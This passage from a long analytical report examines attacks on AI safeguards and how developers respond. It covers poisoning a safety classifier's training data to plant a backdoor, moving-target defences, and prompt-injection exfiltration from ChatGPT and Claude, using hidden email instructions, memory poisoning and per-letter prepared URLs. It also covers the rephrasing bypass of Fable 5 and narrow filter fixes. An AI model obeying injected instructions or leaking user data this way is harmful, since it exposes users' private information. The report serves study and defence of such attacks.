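This was only one kind of attack, and the researchers did not adapt it to the new model. Nasr and colleagues had already beaten a SecAlign model by searching for better prompt injections, but their search relied on seeing how close each attempt came to succeeding. A developer has no reason to show outsiders the variants it generates, so an attacker would probably have to practise on a copy and hope that the developer used the same model and a similar procedure.

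Protecting this step seems worthwhile because simpler attacks did much less damage. When the researchers tried to make the classifier block a product's name without interfering with the model that wrote the variants, the classifier blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about the product. The backdoor is a greater concern because it also worked on a much smaller classifier, Prompt Guard 2, and when the researchers put corrupted examples straight into the training set. A developer has to protect every route into that data.

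Defenders could also add more harmless examples, but Huang and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Their broad attack succeeded even though half the training set was harmless requests from the same collection the attacker had used. They think harmless examples might have to outnumber the rest by orders of magnitude, which could slow the response.

### What a real attack would have to get past

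The researchers retrained one main classifier on a small training set, and nobody reviewed the submissions or the variants. A company might have people read at least a sample of them, especially after a publicized incident. It might also limit how many examples it takes from one account. The attacker would then need several accounts or a public jailbreak that other people copied.

A company's training set may also be much larger and include examples from paid testers and its own staff. If each jailbreak were multiplied as before, an attacker would need 1,800 submissions to corrupt 1% of a set of 600,000 examples. But Huang and colleagues cite Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of corrupted examples, regardless of the training set's size. If this also holds for safety classifiers, extra data would offer less protection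 than the 1% calculation suggests.

Testing before release would catch some of these attacks. In the experiment, the researchers decided when to stop training by checking how well the classifier recognized jailbreaks, which doesn't measure how it treats harmless requests. A developer who compared the old and new classifiers on harmless questions from many fields would easily notice that the share of legal questions flagged had jumped from almost 0% to 98%. Such a test is less likely to include a rare product name, and it could find a backdoor only if it happened to include harmful requests with the concept that triggers it.

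Even a successful backdoor would defeat only one safeguard. The model might still refuse the request, and an output filter might block the answer if it was not trained on the same poisoned data. The false-positive attack is probably more practical because one faulty filter is enough to block a harmless user, although this attack does not give the attacker any forbidden help.

Before publishing their findings, Huang and colleagues shared them with the organizations they thought might be affected. Their evidence comes from their own tests, and they describe no attack on a deployed system. A developer that keeps the jailbreaks it trained on for each update could search them later for this kind of corruption. Finding any would be strong evidence that an attacker anticipated the developer's response, because the corruption does nothing unless the developer trains on it.

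## Moving-target defences and how they fare in tests

An attacker who probes a defence or practises on a copy of it needs the defence to stay much the same until the attack. A moving-target defence keeps changing its configuration so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Randomized patrols in security games rely on a similar idea.

### Shuffling, diversity and redundancy

Moving-target defence comes from network security. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, trace it to the 1970s, when engineers began running several versions of a program so that one fault would not stop them all. It became a research field after a US government programme promoted it in 2009. Researchers assume that nobody can build a perfectly secure system, so they try to make attacks slower and less certain.

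Cho and colleagues describe three kinds of moving-target defence. Shuffling rearranges settings, for example by giving each computer a new network address every few minutes. Diversity provides the same service with different components, such as Windows and Linux servers, so that an exploit for one may fail on the other. Redundancy adds spare components, which keep the service running if an attacker disables one. The three work best together, because shuffling between only two kinds of software achieves little and identical spares give the attacker more ways in.

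*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) gives two examples of shuffling that are already routine: computers place programs' data at random positions in memory, which makes some exploits harder, and radios hop between channels to avoid jamming. Cho and colleagues describe a survey of 120 security experts on 39 techniques, in which randomizing memory was among the most cost-effective and randomizing the network was the least.

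The defender also has to decide when to move, because moving too often disrupts the service. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) points out that shuffling at regular intervals would interrupt car chargers' active sessions, which is also what the attack does. Its defence therefore moves only in response to an event. But that makes the response predictable, and an attacker who can trigger a move might use it to cause interruptions.

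Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026), in *MTD-Playground*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of shuffling in a small emulated company network. Their attacker broke into a web server, moved on to an internal server and stole data from a database. When the network chose new random paths between machines every 10 seconds, copying the data took 12.7 to 14.8 seconds instead of 2.5. Processor use on the computer that controls the network rose from 7.6% to 14.9%, and the delay on the outside connection rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds. The service ran without interruption, and some internal connections became faster. The extra 10 to 12 seconds would not stop the theft on their own, but they could help a defender who is already watching.

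The researchers also report that attacks succeeded only 4% to 20% of the time, but they calculated these figures from assumed attacker speeds. If the attacker needs 3 seconds to scan the network and 5 to exploit what the scan finds, and the paths change every T seconds, the chance that the scan is still valid is

(T − 8)/T

This is 20% when T is 10. An attacker who has to do it twice succeeds 4% of the time. An attacker who needs only 5 seconds in total would succeed 25% of the time.

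The formula also applies only if the attacker starts at a random moment. An attacker who noticed a change and started right after it would have 10 seconds for an 8-second job, and would succeed every time. A fixed schedule therefore lets an attacker anticipate the next change, and varying the intervals would make this harder.

### Choosing at random among several models

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies moving-target defence to image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing an image. The defence keeps several neural networks trained for the same task and picks one at random for each image. The researchers treat this as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker knows the networks and how often the system uses each one, but not which one will receive a given image.

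In one test, they trained three networks to read handwritten digits and built an attack for each. These are the shares of altered images that each network misread:

| Network | Attack built for the first | Attack built for the second | Attack built for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (convolutional) | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Second (multilayer perceptron) | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Third (recurrent) | 64% | 76% | 90% |
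| MTDeep's random choice | 71% | 71% | 71% |

MTDeep used the first network 27.4% of the time, the second 6.1% and the third 66.5%. With these probabilities, all three attacks work equally well, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. The best single network would have misclassified 88% of the images under the attack built for it, and an equal mix of the three would have misclassified 76%.

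Random choice can also make a system worse. When the researchers trained the same three networks to resist attacks, the best one misread 20% of altered images in the worst case, while choosing among the three with equal odds misread about 24%. Based on their figures, the best mix, which leaves out the weakest network, would have misread about 16%. One of the attacks used for these numbers was tested on only 20 images, so the differences are uncertain.

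Even at its best, MTDeep was a weak defence, and the tests probably overstate how well it works. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that MTDeep uses so few models that an attacker who knows them all might fool every one with a single altered image. Sengupta and colleagues built each attack against a single network, so they did not test this.

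### Renewing a pool of models

A defender can also replace the models over time. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) describe two versions of a system that keeps a pool of 10 variants of one base model. The system makes each variant by randomly altering the base model's weights and retraining it on differently transformed images, and it also trains some variants on attacks. It classifies each image using the variant with the most confidence in its answer, and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries.

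Morphence's benefit depended heavily on the attack. On a standard set of small colour photographs, one strong attack reduced the unprotected model's accuracy to 1.3%, while the first version of Morphence was still 41% to 45% accurate. Under another attack, both were about 10% accurate, because images that fooled the base model also fooled the variants.

The second version of Morphence sends suspicious images to the variants trained on attacks. This raised accuracy under the second attack to 28% at one setting and 52% at a stricter one. At the stricter setting, accuracy on ordinary images was 79.4%, compared with 83.6% for the base model. Both attacks targeted the base model instead of the changing pool, so these tests provide little evidence of how Morphence would fare against an attack designed for it.

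Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested MTDeep, Morphence and two similar defences against attackers who altered malicious programs so that the detector would accept them. In one method, the attacker trained four substitute models on the defence's answers and submitted only programs that fooled at least three of them. On Android malware, up to 96% of these programs also fooled the defence. On Windows malware, where the attacker could add features but not remove them, up to 42% did. In a simpler method, the attacker kept altering a program and resubmitting it, and beat most of the defences in fewer than 150 queries.

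Some of the defences hardly changed. MTDeep's calculations led it to use only one model, and DeepMTD created new models only when it was idle. With MTDeep, DeepMTD and Morphence, a program that passed once kept passing when the researchers submitted it 100 times.

Morphence did change its models, but the researchers could work out when. They submitted the same program thousands of times and inferred from the changing answers that the pool lasted at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next change. Rashid and Such therefore recommend that the timing of changes not depend only on what users do.

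The fourth defence, StratDef, chose among more varied models and was often harder to beat. After the simpler attack, programs that had passed once passed again only about 54% of the time on two of the three collections of software, but they passed every time on the third.

### Varied prompts for language models

There is little published research on moving-target defences for language models. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, divides jailbreak defences into those that change the prompt, those that change the model and those that add a detector, with no separate class for moving-target defences.

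The existing work mostly varies the prompt. Many applications put markers around a user's text so the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them to make part of the text look like instructions. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes choosing a pair of markers at random from a list for each request.

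In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) point out that if a marker from the fixed list leaks, attackers can use it against later requests. They instead generate a new pair of markers for every prompt. In a test of 16 prompt injections on Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced one injection's success rate from 88% to 38%. Another injection had exposed markers from the fixed list in 47% of cases, but with newly generated pairs it exposed none that would still work in a later request.

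The 38% success rate is still high if the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, five give the attacker a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, which is slightly higher than the chance of a single attempt succeeding against the old defence. Unpredictable markers also do nothing against an injection that works without imitating them.

There seem to be no published tests of rotating safety classifiers or randomized checks for language models. Developers replace classifiers through rapid response or regular retraining, but to block new attacks rather than to be unpredictable.

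### Ten attempts against five configurations

Suppose a developer has five versions of a safety classifier, and a jailbreak gets past only one of them. The jailbreak always works if the developer always uses that version, but each attempt has only a 20% chance of success if the system picks a version at random for every request. An attacker who makes ten attempts then has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). If the first failure ends the attacker's access, this falls to 20%, because the first attempt has to work.

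| Defence | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the vulnerable version | 100% | 10 |
| Random version, failures are free | 89% | 2 |
| Random version, first failure ends access | 20% | 0.25 |

Randomness therefore helps mainly when attackers lose something with each failed attempt. When they lose nothing, it still reduces the number of successes, which matters if the attacker wants to send thousands of fraudulent messages but makes little difference if they need a single dangerous answer.

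Ending access after one blocked request would be hard on ordinary users. Even at the 0.05% false-positive rate of Anthropic's two-step system, a person who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. If the developer waits for three blocked requests, only about 1.4% of such users lose access, but the attacker's chance of success rises to 49%. If the attacker can easily open new accounts, one attempt on each of ten accounts brings the chance of success back to 89%.

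The developer could also run all five versions on every request and block it if any of them flags it. This jailbreak would then never get through. But running five classifiers takes about five times as much computing power, and their false positives add up. If each version wrongly blocks a different 0.05% of harmless requests, together they block 0.25%. Rashid and Such tested a similar veto system for malware. It was one of the hardest to beat, but had a much higher false-positive rate than most of the others. Choosing a version at random makes more sense when running every check would take too much computing power or cause too many false alarms.

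### Averages, shared weaknesses and inconsistent answers

The 20% chance in the example assumes the attacker keeps using the same jailbreak. A more careful attacker would try several, repeat each one, and develop whichever succeeds most often. Rashid and Such's attacker did something similar by requiring a program to fool three of four substitute models. On Android malware, this raised the success rate against most defences from about 50% to over 65%.

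Defenders can reply that this takes more attempts. An attacker may need dozens of tries to tell a jailbreak that works 40% of the time from one that works 20% of the time, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. But a moving-target defence does not detect attacks by itself, so Rashid and Such recommend combining it with a system that looks for suspicious series of queries.

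Shared weaknesses are a more serious problem. If one jailbreak beats all five versions, choosing among them at random gives no protection against it. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with a score called differential immunity, which is close to 1 if every attack that fools one network fails completely on at least one other. Their three digit-reading networks scored 0.29, and six well-known networks for classifying photographs scored 0.34.

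Language models probably have the same problem, since strong jailbreaks kept most of their effect when Chang and colleagues moved them between separately trained models. Retraining the same classifier from a different random starting point is therefore unlikely to give much protection. Using different kinds of models may work better, as it seemed to for StratDef, but the developer then has to maintain several good classifiers instead of one. Similarly, choosing at random among possible fixes would frustrate an attacker's predictions only if the fixes blocked different things.

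Users may also dislike a system that gives different answers to the same question. StratDef's answers for the same program varied by an average of 5.7% on one set of Android software and 2.7% on the Windows set. Chatbot users might learn to resend a blocked question until it gets through, which would make them harder to tell apart from attackers.

A developer could reduce this problem by giving each account one configuration for a week. An attacker could then study that configuration all week, but a jailbreak found on one account might fail on most others. This could help after a publicized incident, when many people try the same jailbreak at once.

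### Showing attackers false features

Defenders can also deceive attackers. Cho and colleagues distinguish deception from moving-target defence, which makes information go out of date but doesn't have to include anything false. Defenders can combine the two. A decoy may delay an attacker with little effort from the defender, who can then change the real configuration once the attacker recognises the decoy.

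Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, calculated how a defender should disguise a network when the attacker chooses targets by their visible features. Each disguise uses part of a limited budget. Their example is a credit bureau with 10 machines. The attacker wants Linux machines that run both a database and a mail service. Five database servers fit, and the defender loses 0.4 if an attack succeeds on any of three of them and 0.8 on either of the other two. The attacker picks one of the five at random, so the expected loss is 0.56.

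The best disguise hides the mail service on the two most valuable servers and makes an ordinary mail server look like a Linux database server. Four machines now seem to fit what the attacker wants, and an attack on the mail server causes a loss of only 0.1. The expected loss falls by 42%, to 0.325. Against another attacker, who wants Windows machines with a particular file-sharing service, the best disguise halves the loss.

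These results are calculations about modelled attackers, not measurements from a real network. The defender first has to learn what the attacker wants, which gives the attacker a chance to mislead it. Shi and colleagues proved that the defender can still learn approximately correct preferences if the attacker falsifies a small enough share of the data. In a simple case with six features and an attacker who chooses even the least attractive machine 5% of the time, the proof guarantees estimates within 30% of the truth only if no more than about 0.02% of the data is false. The method may tolerate more in practice.

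An attacker may also become suspicious of a target that looks too good. The model can include this suspicion if it is already part of the attacker's behaviour, but Shi and colleagues leave open how it would change over repeated attacks.

An AI developer could similarly give suspected attackers answers that look useful but are wrong. The attackers would waste time and might not notice that the jailbreak had failed. But a harmless user mistaken for an attacker would unknowingly receive bad information, which is worse than being refused.

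### Kerckhoffs's principle and secrecy about fixes

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should need to be secret. Engineers now apply this principle to security systems generally, because a design is likely to leak eventually and is hard to replace. Rashid and Such similarly recommend designing moving-target defences on the assumption that attackers will learn settings such as Morphence's query limit, so that this knowledge does not help them much.

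AI safeguards have nothing that works quite like a key. A good key has far too many possible values to try them all, and Cho and colleagues say that a moving target also needs a vast number of possible configurations. Five classifiers are far too few. A classifier's weights are secret, but replacing them takes much more work than changing a key, and an attacker can learn a little about the classifier's behaviour from every answer. Dorzhiev and Liu's markers are closer to a key because the system can easily make a new pair for every prompt, but they protect only against attacks that require knowing the markers.

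The case for withholding details of a fix is that they can help attackers, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON and in one of Heldt and colleagues' tests. Knowing which model writes the variants would also help someone poison a developer's training data. Even if the details leak later, withholding them may give the developer time to improve a hurried fix.

Secrecy offers limited protection, since most attacks on MELON succeeded even without inside knowledge. It also makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses. Publication of the designs helped Nasr and colleagues show that 12 defences were much weaker than reported. If a company reports only that a new classifier blocks 99% of uses of one technique, outsiders can't tell whether it is a narrow fix. Customers also can't tell whether the company intended a sudden rise in blocked requests.

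The two sides are easier to reconcile if companies treat the general method separately from the details of a particular fix. Attackers can often guess the method, so publishing it gives away little. Companies could also publish how well the fix works against variants and how many harmless requests it blocks. The training examples, exact thresholds and working details of the original jailbreak are more useful to attackers and less useful to customers, so the case for withholding them is stronger, at least while the fix is new. Trusted outside testers could still see them, and companies should test the fix against attackers who know everything that might leak.

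## What followed three publicized failures of AI safeguards

Companies rarely publish enough about a fix for outsiders to see what it missed. But for three incidents, most of what happened is known from company statements, security researchers and reporters who ran their own tests. Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures in 2024, ChatGPT leaked private data in several ways from 2023 onwards, and a bypass of Claude Fable 5 led to the model's suspension in June 2026.

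### The words Microsoft blocked

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft software engineer, warned the company about Copilot Designer, a tool that makes images from written requests. He did not work on the tool but had tested it in his spare time, and some innocent requests had produced troubling images. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, quotes his complaint that "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualized picture of a woman. Stuff (2024) relays CNBC's report that the tool also drew demons and monsters alongside terms from the abortion debate.

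Microsoft told Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, which made DALL-E 3, the underlying model. He posted an open letter to OpenAI and deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he do so. On March 6, 2024, he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, and the press covered the letters the same day.

Microsoft had changed the tool by March 8, after two days of publicity. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) lists "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, among the newly blocked phrases. The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. Jones had spent three months privately asking for changes, but the prompts he complained about still worked when the story broke.

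The new blocks still let through violent and sexualized images. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports CNBC's finding that the tool still drew car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces. CNBC also found that the words "automobile accident" produced women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars, almost exactly the failure Jones had described to the regulator. When Windows Central's own reporter tried the phrase alone, the tool refused, but it drew an accident when he asked in a full sentence. The two outlets made only a few attempts, and image generators can respond differently to the same words, so the tests don't show how often the filter failed.

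Meanwhile, the tool refused harmless requests. When the reporter asked for an image of "a pro choice person" and then "a pro life person", it rejected both, with a notice that it sometimes blocked safe content by mistake. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that Microsoft even blocked the misspelling "pro choce". Blocking a misspelling doesn't prevent users from asking for the same picture in different words.

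The fix was both too narrow and an overcorrection. It judged requests by their words, although the problem was what the model drew in response to ordinary ones. Someone who wanted a gory picture could choose other words, but a user whose request for a picture of a protester was blocked might not know which word to change. A better fix may have been available, since Jones said that ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of the problems.

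There is no record of anyone planning around the blocks before Microsoft introduced them, but they would not have been hard to predict. The artist Josh McDuffie had shown in December 2023 that specially worded requests could get past the tool's existing safeguards. Windows Central also notes that Microsoft often adjusts the tool only after its images make headlines.

### Data leaks through web addresses

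ChatGPT can leak private data just by opening a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record every address visitors request. If a prompt injection gets ChatGPT to add a private detail to an address and open it, the site's owner can read the detail in those records. Loading an image can leak the detail in the same way, so the user may not notice.

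The security company Radware found a leak of this kind in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources, including the user's email if the user allows it, and writes a report. *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email with hidden instructions caused the agent to send an employee's name and address to an outside server. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's computers instead of the victim's, so an employer monitoring its own network could not have seen the leak. Radware's final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of the same email and reports a 50% success rate for one particular user request.

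Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The public heard about it only in September, through reports such as Paganini's *ShadowLeak* (2025), which appeared on September 18. The publicity can't have prompted the fix, but it showed other attackers what had worked.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how OpenAI responded to leaks of this kind. ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as given, and would not add anything to it even when instructed to. This presumably also blocked some harmless uses, since many websites take a search term as part of the address.

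Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, bypassed the rule by preparing a set of addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened them unaltered, in an order that spelled out the private text. He reported this on September 26, eight days after the news of ShadowLeak. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 81 days later, and Radware published the details on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

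Babo found a similar gap in a second rule. ChatGPT has a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next, and an attacker who can write to it can leave standing instructions there. To prevent this, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterwards, which let Babo make the leak continue in later conversations. He also showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT give harmful advice by altering a stored medical history.

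### An old trick against each new rule

Babo was a reactive attacker, since he got around a rule that already existed, but the trick he used was almost two years old. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had reported the original image leak to OpenAI in April 2023. According to his post *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he noticed OpenAI's first countermeasure that December, a check on whether an image's address was safe. The same day, he tried a separate address for each of 36 letters and digits, and nine got through.

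Other researchers used the same idea against later versions of the check. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* used it when ChatGPT accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* showed that it also worked with links from a search engine that ChatGPT trusted.

Anyone who had read Rehberger's post could have predicted that a rule against altering addresses would not stop attackers from using addresses prepared in advance. An attacker could have had them ready before OpenAI introduced the rule. There is no record of anyone doing this, and Radware presents its method as a response to the rule.

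The rule may still have been useful, because an agent that has to open one page per letter leaks data more slowly and leaves many more traces than one that sends a whole address at once. Rehberger made this point about the first check in 2023, and Imperva concluded that stealing large amounts of data unnoticed had become significantly harder.

### Whether the next restriction has held

In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule, under which ChatGPT automatically opens a web address only if it is in an index built by OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address that contains a user's private details is unlikely to be in the index. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another site or shows the user a warning and lets them decide whether to open it.

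OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but decided it would not be enough. Many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a short list would cause so many false alarms that people might learn to click through the warnings. The index should cause fewer false alarms, but it is likely to miss new pages and links to unlisted documents. OpenAI gave no figure for how often users see a warning.

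It is unclear when the rule took effect. OpenAI's post doesn't identify it as the December fix for ZombieAgent, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates some of the stricter checks to around August 2025. If parts of the rule were already in force then, they did not cover the route Babo used in September. Rehberger also warns that a safeguard helps only where the company's developers remember to apply it.

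Rehberger calls the index a significant improvement but thinks the letter-by-letter trick still works in principle. He reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. The attacker now needs pages that are already in the index, but any large website probably has 36 of them. He suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it hard to spell words with repeated letters. He had not tested the feature recently, so he has not demonstrated that the attack still works.

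Researchers have since found several ways to get data out of ChatGPT without going through the index at all:

- Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) used the workspace in which ChatGPT runs code. The workspace had no ordinary internet access, but it could look up the names of websites, and these lookups could carry data. OpenAI had already found the problem itself and finished fixing it on February 20, 2026.
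- In October 2026, Parameter Labs used the feature that displays small interactive pages inside ChatGPT. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, explains that a signed-in user who opened a shared link could lose private data. OpenAI closed the hole and paid a reward of $5,000.
- The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports another flaw in these page previews, which OpenAI has also patched. It worked even in Lockdown Mode, which Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, describes as a setting that leaves hidden instructions fewer ways to send data out.

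The index seems to have held up fairly well as a rule about web addresses, and OpenAI had promised only to stop silent leaks through the address itself. The index has been only partly successful at keeping private data inside ChatGPT, because each new feature can provide another way for the data to leave.

Anthropic had a similar rule with a similar gap. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links in July 2026. He built a website with links for individual letters, and learned the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude followed. Anthropic, which said it already knew of the problem, stopped Claude from following links on the pages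 it opens. This closes the gap, but it also means Claude can't click through an ordinary website unless the user or the search tool supplies each address.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Microsoft and OpenAI kept their products running while they worked on fixes. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 altogether.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
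| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic describes its new classifier |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows a separate filter on biology |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only spoken evidence of a bypass. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases industry-wide.

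The disagreement depends partly on Anthropic's safety margin. Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous. Anthropic wants to block the dangerous ones and the ambiguous ones, such as requests to find security flaws. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests closest to the ambiguous ones. Anthropic blocks these too, so that someone who gets slightly past the safeguards probably still gets help only with something harmless.

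Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something in the margin or just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one produces a wide range of dangerous behaviors. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

The margin makes the system safer but also makes its failures harder for outsiders to interpret. If a request gets through the margin, the classifier has failed, even if the answer is harmless. Anyone who benefits from a refusal can also exploit the margin, including malware writers who trigger AI safeguards on purpose.

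### How serious the bypass was

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris's account of the Amazon researchers' test. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

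Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defending software requires finding a flaw, fixing it and checking the fix, and she argues that a model can't lose this ability without becoming worse at repairing code. Anthropic's tests support the view that little was at stake, because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

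The safeguard still depended on how the user described the task, since the model did in one form what it had refused to do in another. Anthropic's comparison covers what the researchers obtained, but the test used flaws that weaker models could find, so it can't show whether the same approach would have worked for someone else on flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

The public evidence suggests that the bypass was minor and that a worldwide suspension was disproportionate. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government did not explain its reasoning in the letter. Anthropic reports that researchers at the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

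### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained the new classifier while working closely with the government. The company published no figure for variants of the reported technique to compare with the 99% for the technique itself, and did not say how many additional harmless coding requests the classifier flags.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, like Fable 5, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. For those flaws, the fix may have withheld very little from an attacker. It makes more sense as protection against harder versions of the technique, or as a way to get the model back online. The arrangement is also easier on ordinary programmers, who get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

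Moussouris had in effect predicted that the new classifier would catch more routine coding work. Willison quoted her argument on June 16, two weeks before Anthropic announced this effect. Moussouris was arguing against restrictions, but an attacker who wanted to make Fable 5 less useful to programmers could have followed the same reasoning. Nothing in the record suggests that the Amazon researchers, or anyone else, reported the technique for that purpose.

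There is also no sign that anyone foresaw the suspension, which harmed users far more than the classifier did. But it is now a known precedent, and one jailbreaker has since cited model bans as a reason to withhold a method. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for testing, which might make another sudden order less likely.

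### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of a common standard for deciding which jailbreaks need an urgent response. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the others how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Applied to the Amazon technique, the criteria would probably give these results:

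| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts abilities that existing tools don't | Low, since weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, since it gave access to one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill and few attempts | Uncertain, since the request was simple but the later steps were manual |
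| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Low at first, high once the press described it |

Only the last score would have changed when the story broke. Weighing all four criteria would therefore make it harder to provoke a developer into overcorrecting for a harmless jailbreak just by making it famous. But Anthropic has not said how it will combine the scores, and a government can still act without consulting the scale. Anthropic also planned a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a program for outside researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5.

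### Narrowing the biology filter

The biology filter shows how long a broad block can take to undo, even when the developer always meant it to be temporary. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology queries because the only alternative it saw was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It loosened the filter on August 7, 59 days after the launch.

The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as those about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their research. Harmless and dangerous work are hardest to tell apart in these fields. The coding requests that the June classifier blocks may be hard to allow for the same reason, since fixing a program can reveal how to attack an unpatched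 copy.

### Comparing the three responses

| | Microsoft, 2024 | ChatGPT, 2025 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the fix | Two days after the publicity, three months after the first warning | About seven weeks for ShadowLeak, 81 days for ZombieAgent | At most 18 days after the government's order |
| What the fix targeted | Words in the request | Changes to a web address | One technique and requests that resemble it |
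| What it missed | Other words for the same picture | Addresses prepared in advance | Unknown, since Anthropic published no results for variants |
| Harmless use it affected | Pictures of people on either side of a political debate | Probably pages that need a search term in the address | Some routine coding and debugging |
| Earlier sign of the gap or cost | McDuffie's reworded requests | Rehberger's test in 2023 | Moussouris's argument about repairs |

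Outside pressure seems to have affected the speed of the fixes more than their quality. Under public scrutiny, Microsoft acted within two days and Anthropic within three weeks. OpenAI took much longer to address two flaws that were not yet public, and its first fix still left a gap that researchers had demonstrated years before, so haste can't be the only reason the fixes were narrow.

The fixes were easiest to beat when they followed a simple rule that users could work out. One such rule allowed any address that ChatGPT left unchanged, so Babo didn't have to guess how a classifier would judge his addresses. Anthropic's classifier is harder to predict in detail, but programmers also can't easily tell which harmless requests it will stop.

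In each case, critics or researchers had publicly described the weakness or the downside before the fix. There is no evidence that an attacker used what they had written. However, old reports of similar failures would probably help someone anticipate a fix more than inside knowledge of the company would.

### What case histories cannot show

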